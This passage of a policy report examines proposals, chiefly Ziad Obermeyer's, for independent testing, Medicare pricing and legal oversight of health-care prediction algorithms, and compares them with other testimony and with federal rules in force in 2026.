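Cassidy also objected that a developer would have to retest its product after every update. Obermeyer replied that there were ways to set up "continuous monitoring," but Cassidy was short on time and moved on before Obermeyer could explain.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), a group of legal scholars and business researchers, had described the same dilemma in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*. They asked whether a regulator should authorize only the version of an algorithm it had evaluated or let the algorithm keep learning. According to Health Data Management's *Researchers call on regulators to reduce risks of AI in medicine*, they wanted regulators to focus mainly on continuous monitoring and risk assessment, and less on planning for future changes to the algorithm.

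Monitoring is useful even when the software stays the same, because the conditions in which it is used change. The Playbook gives the example of a hospital that buys new imaging equipment, which could change the data an algorithm receives. But monitoring can be slow. If a product predicts illness over the next year, the hospital has to wait a year to find out whether an update made the predictions worse.

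A developer could avoid that wait by running each new version on the stored test data before release, which would be much cheaper than repeating a drug trial. But a developer who sees the results many times can gradually tune its product to those particular patients, so the testers would need to keep adding new records and limit how much detail they report to the developer.

As with nursing home stays, the records show only how patients did with the care they received. Suppose an algorithm correctly identifies a woman with heart failure as likely to be hospitalized soon, and a nurse prevents the hospitalization by calling her every week. The monitoring data will show a high risk score and no hospital stay, which looks like a mistake. A useful algorithm could therefore seem to become less accurate after a hospital adopts it.

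When a program has limited places, an auditor could partly get around this by comparing patients just above the enrollment cutoff with patients just below it, who were about equally sick but less likely to get the extra help. The comparison would also provide some evidence about benefit, which an accuracy test lacks, at least for patients near the cutoff.

### Who has the data

These tests require someone other than the developer to have a large, varied set of patient records. Obermeyer acknowledged that getting the data was "a non-trivial problem." In his written answers, he asked health and child welfare agencies to open their data to researchers, and he urged Rhode Island to let more people outside the state use its database of insurance claims. But claims would help an auditor less than medical records, because they often leave out test results.

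He also asked Congress to support partnerships between government and industry that would supply diverse data for training and testing. He said the FDA was looking into a "national quality assurance lab," where developers could securely upload algorithms for testing on independent data. Mello wanted Congress to fund a network of such laboratories, which would develop standards and test products for organizations that could not afford to do it themselves.

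Obermeyer was still asking for easier access to health data nearly two years later. In *Obermeyer Written Testimony* (2025), submitted to the House oversight committee, he wrote that "red tape and frictions in access" left American health data badly underused. He wanted clearer federal guidance on removing patients' identities from notes, images and signals such as heart tracings, and he said vendors should not be able to "choke off access." He also praised public benchmarks for driving competition. Such benchmarks would suit his testing proposal if they published the scores but kept the patient records private, since developers could otherwise train their algorithms on the test data.

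Obermeyer's working example of an independent laboratory was Dandelion Health, a company he co-founded. In 2024 he described a free service that let any developer upload an algorithm to Dandelion's secure system. Dandelion would run it on a national dataset and send back a report on its performance, with separate results by geography, race, ethnicity, age, gender and socioeconomic status. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and the SCAN Foundation supported the service.

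Obermeyer disclosed his connection to Dandelion. It matters because he was asking Congress to require a kind of test that his own company offered. The service was free, but a legal requirement could make Dandelion's data and expertise much more valuable. Calls for rigorous evaluation from Mello and Katherine Baicker, a health economist who also testified, support his case for outside testing.

Dandelion also supplies developers with data, so it could end up testing its own customers' algorithms. If a developer had trained its algorithm on Dandelion's records, a test on the same records would not be independent. Dandelion would have to reserve some patients' records for testing, and a regulator would need to verify that it had.

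The free service was also voluntary, and it sent its report to the developer, who could withhold a bad result. A mandatory system would have to send the results to the hospitals and public programs considering buying the product.

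## Payment, regulation and legal liability

A hospital can buy a product despite seeing a bad test result, and a developer who expects to fail can refuse to take the test. Obermeyer therefore proposed ways for the government to enforce his two requirements. In his written answers to Wyden for the Senate Finance Committee, he described two "levers" that Congress could use. One, which he called the most powerful, is what public programs pay for. The other is a legal duty on developers.

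### A price announced in advance

Obermeyer told the podcaster Claudia Williams (2024), in *Untangling AI Bias with Dr. Ziad Obermeyer*, that people who build health algorithms worry about getting FDA clearance but worry more about whether anyone will pay for their products. He thinks this uncertainty causes "dramatic underinvestment." CMS could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a price before the product exists. Economists call such a promise an advance market commitment, and donors have used one to speed up the supply of vaccines to poor countries.

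The scheme he described to Wyden would work like this:

1. CMS picks an expensive problem that doctors could treat better if they caught it early. His examples were dialysis, end-stage heart failure, frailty and osteoporosis.
2. Analysts estimate how much a prediction is worth per patient, using standard cost-effectiveness methods.
3. CMS announces what it will pay a hospital or doctor each time they run a qualifying tool on a patient. The price can be higher than the cost of running the software, because the aim is to attract investment.
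4. A tool qualifies only if it meets targets for accuracy and equity on a third party's data. CMS could pay more for better performance, so that the first product to qualify would not become a monopoly.
5. The price falls over time on a set schedule.
6. CMS could then switch to paying for the outcome it wants, such as keeping a patient off dialysis.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool predicts kidney failure and costs $5 per patient to run. For every 1,000 patients it scores, doctors spend an extra $100,000 on early treatment. Two patients stay off dialysis for longer, which saves $180,000, and between them they gain a year of life, which CMS values at $100,000. The tool is worth

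($180,000 + $100,000 − $100,000) ÷ 1,000 = $180 per patient

CMS might reasonably announce a price of $100. At $5, the developer would never recover the cost of its research, and at $180, the public would get no net benefit.

But if doctors act on only half of the warnings, the benefits and the treatment costs both fall by half. The tool is then worth $90, and Medicare overpays by $10 every time someone uses it. The accuracy test in step 4 would not detect this. CMS would need evidence about what doctors do with the predictions before it could set the price, and Obermeyer did not say where that evidence would come from. Paying for outcomes would deal with the problem eventually, but he said only that CMS "could" do this.

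On the podcast, Obermeyer gave too little weight to the price, saying that "it almost doesn't matter what that price is" and that Medicare could unleash innovation "at zero cost." Medicare can announce a price for free, but it would then have to pay it. A fee for each use also gives hospitals a reason to run the tool on patients who are very unlikely to benefit, which is the sort of waste he wants AI to reduce.

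The Affordable Care Act bars Medicare from using a cost per quality-adjusted life-year as a threshold for coverage or reimbursement. That measure counts a year lived with a disability as less than a full year. In his written testimony, Obermeyer referred to plain life-years, which count every year equally, but Congress might still have to clarify that CMS could base a price on them.

The scheme's biggest limitation is that it would reach only tools billed to Medicare, such as one that a hospital runs on a patient. Withholding the fee would put no pressure on an insurer that uses an algorithm to refuse care, because the insurer does not bill Medicare for running it. The same is true of a care-management score like the one in the 2019 study, if a health system buys it out of its own budget.

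Obermeyer told Williams that prediction could prevent more illness in Medicaid than in Medicare, whose members are often already sick. But a developer can get national Medicare data from one place, whereas collecting Medicaid data is "a 50 stop process." And if a state paid for prevention, much of the savings might go to Medicare years later.

### Siemens wanted payment first

Peter Shen of Siemens Healthineers asked the same senators for a different policy, under which CMS would pay separately for clinical AI for five years, based on cost data from manufacturers. To qualify, a service would need to have FDA clearance, fall within Medicare's covered benefits, and give doctors clinical information that supports their decisions.

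Shen complained that inconsistent payment by CMS discouraged hospitals from adopting the technology, especially in rural and underserved areas. A study cited by Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey gave this some support. It found that CMS was paying for fewer than 20 AI medical services, most of which had fewer than 1,000 claims nationally in 2023.

Both men wanted predictable payment but disagreed about what a developer should have to prove first. Obermeyer would pay for a tool only after it passed an independent test, and the amount would depend on how much health it produces. Siemens would base payment on what the tool cost to make and use the five years to collect evidence of its value. Under the Siemens plan, a company would supply the figures that determined its own payment, and one with high costs could earn more than a rival that built an equally good product cheaply.

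The best argument for the Siemens plan is that some evidence becomes available only once hospitals use a product. In the kidney example, CMS could not learn how often doctors act on the warnings until doctors started getting them. A short trial payment, with a requirement to report results, would provide that information without committing Medicare to five years of fees.

In his written answers, Sendak suggested a useful addition to either plan. He wanted hospitals to regularly report how their AI products were performing, and CMS to adjust its payments to a hospital if a product stopped producing value there.

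### A legal duty before use

Obermeyer's second option is direct regulation. Congress would require developers to meet both requirements "before tools are used for patient care." This could cover products that payment rules cannot reach because nobody bills them to Medicare.

Obermeyer did not specify an agency to run the system, a penalty for developers who ignored it or a score that would count as failing. It is unclear whether an insurer's coverage tool is "used for patient care." An insurer would probably argue that it only decides what to pay for, so a law meant to cover payer algorithms would have to include them explicitly.

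Mello warned that courts increasingly expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives agencies power over matters as significant as AI. She also thought legislation should not include detailed technical standards, because nobody knew what the best standards would be in two years. Obermeyer's two requirements are short enough to avoid this problem, since Congress could write them into law and leave an agency to set and revise the pass marks.

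Others would put more of the duty on the organizations that use AI. Wyden's Algorithmic Accountability Act would require health systems to assess regularly whether their tools produce harmful bias. Mello suggested that Medicare require hospitals, as a condition of participation, to vet AI tools before deployment and monitor them afterward. Few hospitals could afford to ignore that condition, though small ones would struggle to meet it.

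The Playbook suggests a softer option, in which accreditors certify organizations that have completed its four steps. By September 2026, the federal standards institute NIST, the hospital accreditor the Joint Commission and an industry group, the Coalition for Health AI, offered certification. But *SHP Launches Podcast on Questions Reshaping Health Policy* (Duff-Brown, 2026), a summary of an interview with Mello, describes certification as voluntary and therefore uneven.

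### Other remedies for coverage denials

The senators heard two other proposals for stopping insurers from using algorithms to wrongly deny care, as UnitedHealthcare allegedly did with naviHealth's algorithm. Mello told Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada that there were few alternatives to human review, but that the review had to be meaningful. A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleged that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied with the help of an algorithm that did not use AI.

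Mello wanted CMS to set concrete standards, including for when a reviewer must contact the patient's doctors or family before confirming a denial. She also wanted CMS to look closely in its audits at denials that involved algorithms and at how often insurers reversed them.

When Wyden asked what his investigators should look for in Medicaid plans, though, Mello said they should not treat successful appeals as proof that humans were correcting the software's errors. Most Medicaid patients never appeal, so errors can go uncorrected even if 90 percent of appeals succeed. She suggested asking the insurers' reviewers in confidence what would happen to them if they overruled the software.

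Obermeyer answered the same question mainly by asking for better access to Medicaid data. He thought AI could help people establish their eligibility and help investigators find abuses by the plans. Wyden had just described Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care hours fell by 40 percent after the state used an algorithm to reassess her benefits. Obermeyer's proposal might eventually expose a pattern of wrongful denials, but it would be little help to someone like Dobbs, who needed someone with the power to restore her hours.

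Human review and Obermeyer's tests catch different errors. A careful reviewer can protect one patient from an error but may not notice that the software treats a whole group badly. Auditing the software with his tests can reveal that pattern, but usually too late to help the patients already affected.

Warren went further, saying CMS should prohibit Medicare Advantage plans from using algorithms in coverage decisions until it could verify that the tools reliably followed Medicare's coverage rules. Obermeyer also wanted proof before use, but he would judge the tools against what happened to patients. A tool might correctly predict that similar patients leave a nursing home after 17 days on average, but the insurer has to keep paying for a patient who still meets Medicare's criteria on day 18.

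A ban would also not stop people from making bad decisions without software. Warren herself cited a 2019 finding by the health department's inspector general that nearly one in five payment denials by Medicare Advantage insurers broke coverage rules. That figure covered denials in general, so it doesn't show that algorithms were to blame.

### Discrimination law and state investigations

Government lawyers can also take action against an algorithm that is already in use. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in the Playbook that their approach to bias "parallels discrimination law" and could guide civil investigations. An investigator would first ask a company for a list of its algorithms, then compare the ideal and actual targets of each to decide which to examine.

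Their legal example is *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about a prison system that required guards to meet a minimum height and weight. The prison system used size as a proxy for the strength the job required, but did not test applicants' strength. The Court ruled that the requirement discriminated against women. The algorithm in the 2019 study similarly used cost as a proxy for health need.

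The comparison explains label choice bias well, but a patient would not necessarily win in court. *Dothard* was an employment case, and the rules for suing a hospital are different. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals could not sue to enforce federal rules against policies that have unequal racial effects but no discriminatory intent. That left much of the enforcement to government agencies, and in April 2025 an executive order required federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

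State officials therefore matter more. On October 25, 2019, the day after the study came out, New York's financial and health departments wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group. They in effect asked for an audit, telling the company to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*.

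California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a broader inquiry in August 2022. He wrote to the leaders of hospitals and other facilities and demanded lists of the tools they used for clinical decisions, population health, operations and payment, according to Mintz's *California Attorney General Probes Bias in Health Care Algorithms* (2022). This demand closely resembles the Playbook's first step. Obermeyer told the Senate that he had worked with state attorneys general, but he didn't name them or describe the cases, so the resemblance is not evidence that he advised Bonta.

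States have since passed their own AI laws. Broad ones, such as those in Texas and Utah, often give enforcement power to attorneys general and consumer protection offices, according to Compliance Today (2026).

### Lawsuits and a "safe space"

Obermeyer has also complained about how the fear of lawsuits affects companies. He told Williams that engineers at the company in the 2019 study were glad to help fix the algorithm, but that the company's response "took a turn for the worse" as its legal and risk-management departments became involved. When Williams brought up Mello's work on malpractice and on safe environments for discussing risky decisions, Obermeyer said he wished companies had "a safe space" to acknowledge their mistakes.

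The show notes call this idea a "safe harbor," a legal term for protection from liability that a company gets by meeting set conditions. In the interview, Obermeyer did not use the term, propose any conditions or ask for immunity, so it would be wrong to count a safe harbor among his policy proposals.

His wish is in some tension with the Playbook, because a hospital that follows the guide will write down which of its algorithms are at high risk of bias. That list would be very useful to investigators, so the hospital's lawyers might not want it written. Lawmakers could protect organizations that find a problem, report it and fix it promptly, while still punishing those that hide one. Obermeyer has not publicly worked out such a compromise.

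Obermeyer does not appear to have said whether a doctor, a hospital or a developer should pay when an algorithm injures a patient. In Fronteras Desk's *Experts*, a report on a round table, he said patients like to think of AI as a tool because they can picture "a person that is accountable for their care." He was describing what patients want from their doctors, so the remark is weak evidence of his views on malpractice law.

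According to Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI's Role in Medicine* (2024), an interview with Mello and Neel Guha, patients typically sue hospitals for negligence when a system used to manage care causes harm. If a doctor relied on a wrong prediction, patients may sue the doctor for failing to catch the error and the developer for selling a defective product. Obermeyer's requirements would give both sides more evidence, since a patient's lawyer could show that a hospital had ignored a failed test and a developer could cite a test its product had passed.

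### Federal rules in late 2026

None of the main federal rules fully meets Obermeyer's two requirements. HTI-1 came closest to meeting the first, but its AI labels disappear on December 28.

| Rule or program | Must someone state exactly what the tool predicts? | Must someone test it on independent data, by group? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review of software that counts as a device | Partly: the maker declares its intended use | Partly: the FDA reviews evidence from the maker | Review before sale |
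| Decision-support software outside device regulation | No | No | A clinician who can check the reasoning |
| Section 1557, as finalized in 2024 | No | No | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination |
| Medicare Advantage coverage rules | No | No | Attention to individual circumstances and review by a professional |
| WISeR | Not among the announced safeguards | Not among the announced safeguards | Clinicians who review refusals |

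The FDA issued new guidance on decision-support software on January 6, 2026. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a law firm's summary, software is likely to avoid device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options rather than commands, and lets a clinician evaluate its reasoning. Software that interprets images or signals, gives time-critical instructions, or doesn't show its logic will likely face FDA oversight. Obermeyer's system for predicting sudden cardiac death reads the waveform of an electrocardiogram, so it would probably be regulated.

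Opinions differ on how much the FDA's revised guidance changed. Orrick, in *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026), emphasizes that the FDA expanded its "enforcement discretion," which means choosing not to enforce rules that could apply. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, say the agency relaxed key requirements, and they want safety research to keep up with deployment. But Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), says the guidance keeps many of the FDA's earlier policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. In practice, the guidance will most likely let more borderline products reach patients without FDA review.

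For those products, the FDA is relying on doctors to notice mistakes. This is a weak defense against the bias Obermeyer found, which only becomes visible when someone compares thousands of patients. A doctor might see that a patient got a low score because she had few appointments last year, and find that reasonable.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The 2024 rule applied the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. It also required hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Obermeyer would instead start with what a tool is trained to predict, because the 2019 algorithm was biased even though it did not use race as an input. The general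 ban would still have covered such an algorithm, but a hospital would have needed some reason other than the use of race to investigate it.

The Medicare Advantage rule that Mello found too vague took effect in 2024. CMS later proposed to require plans to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system made the decision, but declined to finalize that proposal in April 2025. Even if finalized, it would not have required the independent test Obermeyer wants.

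CMS has also brought AI into traditional Medicare through its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot, which began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery. Under the announced design, a licensed clinician must review any recommendation to refuse payment, and quality measures affect what the companies earn.

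The companies also receive a share of the spending they prevent. Obermeyer's payment scheme is nearly the reverse, since it would pay for a prediction according to the health it produces as well as the costs it avoids. Under WISeR, a wrongful refusal that nobody challenges can look like a saving unless the quality measures or an audit catch it.

Obermeyer's Senate testimony predates the final Section 1557 rule, WISeR and the new FDA guidance, so it does not show what he thinks of them. The Medicare Advantage rule already existed, but he left Mello to discuss it. KFF's short description of its June 2026 interview with him does not mention any particular rule.
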